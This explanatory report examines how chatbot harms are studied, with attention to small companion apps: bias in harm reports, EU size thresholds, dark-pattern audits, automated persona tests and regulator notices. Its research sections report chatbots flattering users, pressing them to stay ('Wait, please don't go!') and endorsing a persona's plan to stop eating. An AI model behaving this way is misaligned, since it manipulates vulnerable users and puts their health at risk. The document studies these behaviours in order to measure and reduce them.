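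| Privacy violations | 73,815 | 13% | Exposure of personal information |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | 12% | Treatment of gig workers |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | 11% | Job losses |
| Actions by agents and devices | 50,670 | 9% | Faulty smart devices |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Security weaknesses | 14,181 | 2% | Tricking models with malicious prompts |
| Copyright and creative work | 9,157 | 2% | Imitation of artists' styles |

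Rowe and colleagues checked the first filter by hand on 100 posts, half flagged and half not, and agreed with its label on 84. Of its 16 mistakes, 15 were false alarms and one was a missed harm post, so it caught 97% of the harm posts in the sample.

The filter probably missed a larger share of the harm posts in the full collection, because there were about nine unflagged posts for every flagged one. If one in 50 of the roughly 5.2 million unflagged posts was about an AI harm, the filter missed about 100,000 harm posts and caught about 80% of them rather than 97%. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single missed post, but it shows why an evenly split sample can overstate how much a filter catches.

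Sorting the posts into categories was even harder. In a check of 60 posts, 89% of the model's category labels were correct, but the two researchers who reviewed them initially agreed on only 72%.

Societal harms rarely appear in these posts. Political disinformation accounts for 2,087 posts, or about one in 275. Concentration of power and environmental damage came up too rarely to get their own categories, although both are in MIT's AI Risk Repository. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing. Rowe and colleagues explain that people find it hard to connect large-scale harms in their own lives to a particular AI product.

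The filter's rules may also have contributed. It accepted posts about hypothetical harms only if the writer was clearly anxious or distressed, so a calm argument that a few companies might gain too much power would probably not have qualified. Changes in institutions do appear in the data when they affect the writer directly, with 24,336 posts about job losses and 22,796 about having no human to appeal to.

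Well-known products also have an advantage in this dataset, despite its size. Rowe and colleagues developed the filter using 90 forums, including several about smaller companion apps such as Kindroid and Paradot. But for the main collection, they dropped any forum with fewer than 60 posts of at least 50 words in a sample from May and June 2026. A forum needed about one such post a day to be included, and the forum of an app that closed in 2025 might well have had too few by then. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population.

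The posts therefore give a good early warning of harms that users can feel and describe, but are a poor guide to harms that people do not notice or that affect someone other than the user.

### How equal harm can produce unequal evidence

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A service with 100 million users harms one in 100,000 of them, and 5% of those cases lead to a public report. Another 200 small apps, with 50,000 users each, harm one in 10,000 of their users, and 0.2% of those cases lead to a public report. The large service and the small apps each harm 1,000 people, but the large service accounts for 50 of the 52 reports.

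| | One large service | 200 small apps together |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Rate of harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Victims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a case leads to a report | 5% | 0.2% |
| Reports | 50 | 2 |
| Reports per million users | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The large service and the small apps have harmed the same number of people, but anyone who counts reports would attribute 96% of the harm to the large service. Counting reports per user is also misleading. Each user of the small apps is ten times as likely to come to harm, but these apps look safer because they have less than half as many reports per million users.

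The correct calculation also needs the reporting rate:

rate of harm = reports / (users × reporting rate)

For the small apps, this gives 2 / (10 million × 0.002), or one in 10,000. In practice, the number of reports is usually available and the number of users is sometimes available, but nobody knows the reporting rate.

Moderate differences at each step can produce the gap between 5% and 0.2%. Suppose that half of the large service's victims realise that the chatbot played a part, half of those tell someone outside the family, and a journalist or court takes up a fifth of those cases. Then 5% of the victims' cases are taken up (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). If the proportions for the small apps are a fifth, a fifth and a twentieth, the result is 0.2% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05). The proportions differ by a factor of 2.5 at each of the first two steps and 4 at the third, which multiply to a factor of 25.

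Each small app has about five victims, and at least 198 of the 200 apps have no reports. The chance that none of the 1,000 cases is reported is about one in seven. In that case, a regulator who waited for complaints would see no reason to investigate any of the apps.

### Size thresholds in the law

Some laws add to the imbalance by requiring the most information from the largest services. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service among the 28 services in this group, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very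 large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties did not yet apply in early December 2026.

ChatGPT had passed the threshold long before. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of its search feature by October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), a legal commentary that argued for the designation. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives a later figure of 159.1 million.

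Designation will produce a great deal of new evidence about ChatGPT. OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, reduce them, pay for independent audits and publish a record of the advertisements it shows. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data for studies of risks to society, and other researchers will have a right to publicly accessible data. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using the same right of access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries are taking readers away from news sites.

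It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it applies to the part that retrieves information, not to the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the question is still open, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function. If Stan is right, the new duties may not cover many of the long personal conversations in which users have become delusional or suicidal.

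The required assessments cover elections, public health and media diversity, as well as users' wellbeing. They could therefore provide some of the missing evidence on societal harm, while widening the gap between what people know about ChatGPT and about smaller chatbots. The Commission designated Reddit on the same day, which should also make posts like those Rowe and colleagues collected easier to study.

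Even if all their users lived in the EU, each of the 200 small apps in the example would need 900 times as many to reach the threshold, and all of them together have less than a quarter of the required number. A chatbot inside a large platform is an intermediate case. Verfassungsblog (2026) noted in April that the Commission may be able to act against X for including Grok, but not necessarily against Grok itself.

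A threshold makes sense because compliance is expensive. *Searching for Answers* cites estimates that it costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. No company with 50,000 users could pay anything like that. Lawmakers could keep the threshold for audits and full risk assessments but require much less of small companies, such as a short report on each serious incident.

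### The case for studying prominent chatbots

Most users are on the big services, so most of the harm may be there too. In the example, the two groups have equal numbers of victims only because the small apps are ten times as dangerous. If the small apps were as safe as the large service, they would have 100 victims in total, and the large service would account for ten of every 11 victims. Companion apps may also matter less than their number suggests, since few people who use AI for emotional support choose a chatbot marketed for companionship.

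Harm from a large service is also easier to reduce. If a study of that service led the company to make a change that halved the harm, that one company's decision would spare 500 people. Sparing 500 users of the small apps would take similar changes by 200 companies, some of which might not respond when contacted.

Other people can check claims about well-known chatbots. Anyone can read OpenAI's published rules or the complaint in a lawsuit, and another team can repeat a test of Gemini. If a researcher reported alarming replies from an app that closed the following month, nobody could confirm or refute the claim.

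A single well-documented case can also prove that a harm is possible, even if the case is unusual. The ruling against Air Canada established that a customer-service chatbot can cost a passenger money by giving wrong advice. Selection bias therefore matters much less for claims that a harm can happen than for claims about how often it does.

These arguments justify studying prominent chatbots first, but they are weaker reasons to study only those. The first argument holds only if small apps are not much more dangerous, and researchers cannot determine that from reports of harm. They would have to examine a sample of small apps directly.

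### Which findings carry over to other chatbots

Whether a finding about a well-known chatbot applies to an obscure one depends mainly on what caused the result. Some effects come from how people react to certain kinds of reply, and similar replies from another chatbot will probably have similar effects. Others depend on a company's safeguards or users, which can differ completely between products.

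| Finding about prominent chatbots | Does it apply to less well-known ones? |
|---|---|
| A particular harm can happen | Yes, as a possibility, if the other chatbot has the features involved |
| Agreeable replies make people surer that they were right | Probably, if the replies are similar |
| Models tend to flatter their users | Probably, if developers trained the model on people's approval, but the strength of the tendency will vary |
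| A certain share of users show signs of crisis | No, because the users may be very different |
| Safeguards work well or badly | No, even if both chatbots run on the same model |
| Persuasion could change an election result | Not for one small app, but possibly for many apps that share a model |
| There are few reports of harm | No, because few reports may mean that few people are looking |

The effect of flattery is one of the safer findings to generalise to lesser-known chatbots. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people reacted similarly whether they thought a reply came from an AI or a person, so a different brand name is unlikely to matter much. But the experiments cannot show how often a particular small app flatters its users.

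OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent is much harder to apply to other chatbots. Many people use ChatGPT for everyday tasks like spreadsheets and recipes, so an app marketed to lonely people probably has a higher rate. A bank's chatbot probably has a lower one. At 0.15%, an app with 50,000 weekly users would have 75 such users a week, but the true number could be several times as large.

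Evidence about one product's safeguards doesn't reliably apply even to other products built on the same model, because a firm can change the instructions and use weaker filters. The evidence can also go out of date for the same product. For example, the company behind Replika may since have fixed some of the faults found in data from 2023 and earlier, and introduced others.

Little-known chatbots may pose the same structural risks as well-known ones, even when they get less public attention. Any chatbot company can go bankrupt and try to sell its users' conversations. When Character.AI did so in late 2026, journalists read the filings, state attorneys general objected, and the judge insisted on knowing who the buyer was. An app with 50,000 users could sell equally intimate conversations under the same bankruptcy law without any news coverage.

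## How small and opaque chatbots can be studied

Researchers can examine an app with 50,000 users without waiting for a complaint or a news story. They can install it, talk to it, read its terms and study the communities around it. Some regulators can also order its owner to answer questions, but each of these methods gives incomplete information.

### What is hidden, and from whom

A chatbot is opaque when outsiders cannot check its model, instructions, safeguards, usage or failures. Large firms usually name their models and publish rules for them, but they keep the conversations and most of the complaints private. Small firms may not name the model. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, covers five popular companion apps. None of them disclosed which language models it used or how many. Replika's owner stated in 2023 that it hosted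 and trained its own models, but by March 2026 it had changed its terms to mention models from other companies. Replika's users may therefore have been talking to a different model under the same name.

User numbers are often unclear too. App stores show download counts, which greatly overstate current use. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) cites 30.7 million total downloads for Replika but about 542,000 monthly users.

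Companies also lack some information about their own chatbots. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, points out that a firm using another developer's model may not know what data it was trained on. One firm, Nomi, told eSafety that it no longer recorded the error rates of some of its safety tools, so even someone with full access to the firm's records could not have looked them up.

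### Listing apps in stores

To draw a fair sample of chatbot apps, researchers need a list of them. They build one by searching the app stores with several terms, merging duplicates, applying written rules about which apps count, and recording each app's size. Brigham and colleagues' list of 489 companion apps is the fullest so far.

Comparing the results of two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many apps both missed. Suppose the first search finds 400 apps and the second finds 130, including 100 that the first also found. The first search therefore found 77% of the apps in the second. If it found the same share of all apps, there are about 520 in total (400 × 130 / 100). The two searches found 430 different apps between them, so they missed about 90. They probably missed more than that, because both tend to find the apps that stores rank highly.

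An app store list leaves out websites and shared characters, and it doesn't show how the apps behave. But researchers could repeat the search every month to see how quickly apps disappear and whether a few owners run many of them.

### Inspecting an app by hand

Maribeth Rauh and colleagues did a detailed hands-on inspection of five companion apps for *Playing Games with My Heart*. They started with their list of more than 130 companion apps, kept those that simulated relationships and let users customise a character, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

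In November 2025, a researcher followed the same script in each app on a wiped phone. In the first session, the researcher signed up and created a character. In the second, they explored every menu and free feature and sent a few messages. In the third, they bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled. They also reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications it had sent. Two people independently annotated the recordings of the second and third sessions, then compared their annotations.

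Rauh and colleagues counted 276 dark patterns, which they define as designs that manipulate information or choices in ways that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended this. Of these, 87 involved unclear, missing or misleading information, 100 involved the way the app presented choices, and 89 fitted neither group. A typical example was a large subscribe button beside a tiny cross to decline. Paradot notified users that it was creating memories of them, then showed an advertisement for an upgrade to those who tried to read the memories. It also charged more for white skin tones than for any others.

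The researchers also recorded 171 human-like design features, such as a character that seemed to have feelings or suggested going out for coffee. When the researcher wrote about leaving, Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" At least 67 of these features were part of the interface, so the owners could remove them without changing the model.

| App | Problems with information | Problems with choices | Human-like features | Stereotypes and erotica |
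|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |

The table omits the 89 dark patterns that fitted neither group. Annotators disagreed about 12% of these, twice the average rate. The table also does not rank the apps by danger, because an app with more screens gives annotators more to find, and a false claim about a paid feature counts the same as a small close button. The sessions were too short to show how an app treats someone after six months, and nobody measured whether the designs harmed users. The counts cannot support the argument in the AI Accountability Lab's brief that using known manipulative designs is enough to indicate intent, because the definition used for the counts does not consider intent.

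The same team read the apps' terms and privacy policies. Linky and Nomi claimed the right to use personal data for "any purpose", although European data protection law requires specific purposes. All five apps mentioned training AI on users' data, and the team found no clear and valid legal basis for it. Replika described training as necessary to provide the service, which implies that users cannot refuse. None of the five gave all the required information about where users' data would go, and only Replika had clearly appointed an EU representative, which the law requires of these foreign companies. These are the researchers' legal conclusions rather than court rulings, but anyone can check them against the policies. Italy's data protection authority had already fined Replika €5 million over similar problems.

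Rauh and colleagues chose their five apps partly for their popularity, so the smallest apps on their list remain unexamined. Other hands-on testers have also chosen popular chatbots. For the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), testers talked to five of the most-used "therapist" characters on Character.AI. But the Trinity script would work equally well on an app with 500 users.

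### Automated conversations with invented users

Inspecting apps by hand is slow, and a researcher who sends a few friendly messages may never see how an app responds to someone in trouble. Juneja and Lomidze automated the inspection and tested Replika in five steps.

1. They chose five high-risk groups: people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and men who identify as "incels", an online community known for hostility to women.
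2. Language models drafted descriptions of individual users, and a clinical psychologist selected the most plausible. This produced nine personas, a man and a woman for each group except the incels.
3. A Gemini model played each persona, starting with small talk so that Replika was not responding to a blank account.
4. The persona then went through nine scenarios, four specific to its group and five common to all. A second model checked each message before sending it and asked for a rewrite if it was out of character.
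5. GPT-5 labelled every reply as harmful or not.

Each of the often-quoted 1,674 dialogues is one message and one reply, not a whole conversation. Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of the replies were harmful, although their figures for the separate groups add up to about 14.2%. Replika supported or echoed the persona in 90.9% of its replies. This was mostly harmless, but when a persona announced a dangerous plan, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. The personas with eating disorders fared worst. When one planned to eat nothing for a day, Replika promised support. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful.

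These percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so they do not show how often real users receive harmful replies. GPT-5's labels are also less reliable than they look. They matched human judgement on 86.8% of a sample of 250 pairs, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a program that labelled every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time.

The results for individual scenarios are less certain still, because each group-specific scenario produced only about 32 replies, or 16 for the incel persona. None of Replika's replies to active suicidal thoughts counted as harmful, yet the app did badly in Liao and colleagues' crisis test. The two teams used different scoring rules, conversation lengths and versions of the app. One good result in an automated test is therefore weak evidence that an app is safe.

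The method suits small apps because it needs no cooperation from the company and puts no real user at risk. Juneja and Lomidze controlled Replika through an ordinary web browser, since most companion apps offer no official way for software to connect. But the test has to include the real product. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a set of test conversations in which both the users and the companions are invented. Such a set can help developers build better safety filters, but it cannot show how a particular obscure app behaves.

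### Mapping communities that share characters

Analysts can study the communities that build and share chatbot characters, because testing one app at a time misses these characters. They identify public groups where people discuss characters, follow the links between groups and platforms, sort the characters by their public descriptions, and count them.

In *Character Flaws*, written for Graphika, López G., Siegel and McAweeney (2025) looked for chatbot characters that sexualised minors, promoted eating disorders or self-harm, or expressed hateful or violent extremist views. They counted more than 10,000 characters that sexualised minors. According to CyberScoop, some of them ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so harmful characters on little-known sites may depend on well-known suppliers.

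The count may include near-identical copies, and it misses characters in private groups or with innocent descriptions. Researchers should not fill this gap by talking to the characters, because a test conversation could produce illegal material. In Australia, for example, the legal definition of child abuse material includes AI-generated text. Counting public descriptions and reporting them to the authorities is safer.

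### Conversations that users share

Researchers can learn what happened to users only from real conversations. In a donation study, they recruit users, explain the risks, help them export their chats, remove names and then code the text. The conversations donated to Nguyen and colleagues came only from users of two well-known services.

Donations would be a poor way to find rare harms in a small app. Suppose an app has harmed five of its 50,000 users, and one user in 1,000 donates their chats. Researchers would receive about 50 sets of chats, but there would be only about a one in 200 chance that any came from the five harmed users. Someone who has died or deleted the app in distress cannot volunteer. Researchers could improve the odds of including harmed users by recruiting through clinics and support groups. Donations are more useful for studying how a harmful conversation develops.

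Some users have already posted their chats in public. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 43,851 excerpts from Replika conversations that 7,074 Reddit users had posted over five years. Language models flagged 8,666 of them as possibly unsafe. The researchers checked 2,295 by hand, including many on which the models disagreed, and kept 2,123. Nearly half of these were sexual.

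This mix cannot show how common each problem is in real conversations, although Ren and colleagues suggest it does, because users chose what to post and the researchers then selected mainly what software had flagged. The researchers also used the collection to test how accurately 20 language models judge safety, and accuracy ranged from 26% to about 86%. These scores may be too high, because the human annotator had revised the correct answers after seeing the models' choices. A team that uses a model to screen thousands of chats from small apps should first compare the model's judgments with those of people who have not seen its answers.

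### Leaked conversations

A leak can expose the chats of people who would never have donated them, including those too ashamed to tell anyone. Studying these chats would reduce one source of selection bias, but none of these people agreed to take part, and a chat may identify them even with their names removed. It may also describe a partner or child who never used the app.

Using stolen chats for research could encourage theft, and publishing extracts could hurt the users again. Moore and colleagues withheld full chat logs even though the users had shared them for research. People whose chats have leaked deserve at least as much protection.

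The best argument for using leaked data is that some harms might otherwise stay hidden. A leak might show, for example, that an app had encouraged children to harm themselves and that its owner had ignored their complaints. But a researcher who came across such a file could report it to a regulator without copying or analysing it. If the regulator did nothing, an ethics board could consider whether a small team should examine part of the file under strict security and publish only totals, though curiosity or a shortage of data would not justify doing so.

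Researchers can use the leak itself as evidence without reading private messages. They can record how many people it affected, how long the data was exposed and whether the company warned them. These facts help show how well a company protects its users.

### What regulators can compel

Regulators can legally demand information that researchers can only request. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to the owners of four companion services, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, about how they had protected children in the previous quarter. eSafety says it can enforce the notices through civil penalties. It published a summary of the answers in March 2026.

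The answers give a rare view inside small companies. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, including contractors, and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, and Nomi had only seven employees. None of the four had robust age checks, and all except Chub AI used people's conversations to adjust their models. Nomi's public policies did not identify its models, but the company had to identify them to eSafety. The regulator published only the proportions, and two-thirds were standard commercial models.

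The companies also reported how many user complaints they had confirmed as breaches of their own rules. For self-harm, Character.AI reported 642 for the quarter, Chai 28 and Nomi two. Chub AI had no comparable figure because its rules did not mention self-harm. The numbers therefore depend on each company's size and rules as well as on what happened on its service.

eSafety did not test any of the answers, and one part of its summary is hard to reconcile with another. It lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm, but also reports Chai's statement that a separate model gave such users "resources". An automated test with invented users could have helped to settle the question.

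The notices also coincided with changes to the services. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians, Chai ended free access in Australia, and Nomi reported better detection of harmful material. Chub AI withdrew from the country, which protects children there but not users elsewhere.

An inquiry by America's Federal Trade Commission involves better-known companies and has produced much less public information. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the maker of Grok to provide information about how they tested their chatbots as companions, limited the effects on children and warned users about risks. In June 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that data was arriving and that he expected to publish a report in 2027. Such studies usually take about five years, and he said the agency had picked the firms "very selectively"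 to avoid a long delay. That selection leaves out small companies. The FTC's next demands also went to large firms. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

State laws could eventually cover more companies. JCOTS counted 16 chatbot laws that states passed between January and July 2026. These laws are recent, and such bills commonly require companies to report, often annually, so few reports can have been due by December 2026. JCOTS also warns that state attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce such laws. For Virginia, it suggests reviewing the quality of the reports after one year, which would show whether companies were sending useful information.

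### A sampling plan

Researchers could correct the bias towards famous products by sampling chatbots at random within groups. They would list the products of each kind, such as companions, tutors and customer-service bots, divide each list into size bands, and draw the same number from every band. They would then inspect each sampled product in the same way and run the same automated conversations with it.

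Suppose a team lists 480 companion apps, close to Brigham and colleagues' total. The team tests all 20 large apps, plus 20 from each of the other size bands, to see whether they respond acceptably to a user in crisis.

| Size band | Apps listed | Apps tested | Apps that fail | Share of all apps | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 20 | 6 | 4% | 90% |
| Medium | 100 | 20 | 10 | 21% | 9% |
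| Small | 360 | 20 | 14 | 75% | 1% |

Half of the 60 tested apps fail, but this is a poor estimate for companion apps overall because the team deliberately tested a larger share of the big ones. Weighting each size band's failure rate by its number of apps suggests that about 64% of companion apps fail. Weighting by users instead suggests that about 32% of users are on a failing app, assuming that apps in the same band have equal numbers of users. A regulator needs the first percentage to decide how many companies to inspect and the second to estimate how many people are at risk.

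The following formula gives the margin of error at the usual 95% level:

margin = 1.96 × √(sum over bands of W² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

Here W is a band's share of the total, N is the number of apps in it, n is the number tested and p is the share of tested apps that fail. The large band adds no sampling error, because the team tested every app in it.

The estimate for apps is 64%, plus or minus 16 percentage points. If the team had drawn 60 apps at random from the whole list, the margin would have been about 11 points, so dividing the sample equally between bands made this estimate less precise. But it kept the margin on the estimate for users to about 2 points. A random draw would have included two or three large apps on average, too few to learn much about the services that 90% of users choose.

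Covering every kind of chatbot requires many more tests. Testing 20 products of each of nine kinds would mean 180 products, and the margin of error for each kind could still be as large as 22 percentage points. Dividing the original 60 tests among nine kinds would leave six or seven of each, enough to discover a problem but not to estimate how common it is. Even if 20 small apps all passed, as many as 14% of such apps, or about 50 of the 360, could still be failing.

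Researchers also need different lists to find some kinds of chatbot. They could find customer-service bots by sampling companies from a business register, government bots by checking each agency's website, and talking toys by searching retailers' catalogues. Nobody can draw a proper random sample of chatbot characters that people share privately.

### Which methods reach societal and structural harm

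Most of these methods deal with one product or one conversation at a time, so they are best at finding individual harm or the risk of it.

| Method | Individual | Societal | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store lists | No | No | Partly: owners, closures and numbers of apps |
| Inspection by hand | Risk from design | Little | Yes, for contract terms and pricing if repeated over time |
| Automated conversations | Risk from replies | Risk, if many products make the same mistake | Little, though matching mistakes may reveal a shared supplier |
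| Community mapping | Risk from characters | Signs that a group accepts abuse | Partly: which platforms and models a group depends on |
| Shared or leaked chats | Harm, if users describe what happened | Little | Little, except that a leak may show poor security |
| Compelled answers | Harm, if they include complaints | Possible, if they include detailed usage data | Yes: staffing, suppliers and use of conversations |

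Researchers could look for a risk to society by asking 200 small apps the same questions about voting or health and checking how often they give the same wrong answer. This would show whether the apps' errors were correlated, but not whether anyone believed the wrong answers.

Surveys could measure people's beliefs, but they reach very few users of any one small app. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children, about six (0.3%) had ever used Nomi. To study these users, researchers would have to group many apps together or recruit users directly.

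The main difficulty in studying structural harm is showing change over time. A single inspection can show that a company uses people's chats for training, but not whether it did so a year earlier. The AI Accountability Lab could see that Replika had begun to rely on outside models only because it compared two versions of the app's terms. Researchers could do this for hundreds of small apps by saving their terms, prices and store pages every month. This would cost little and preserve evidence about apps that later close.

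Regulators could also question the companies that supply the models. A few companies sell access to the most widely used ones, and their billing records should show which businesses pay for it. A handful of notices could therefore identify many small chatbots that no store lists, but not those running on downloaded models.
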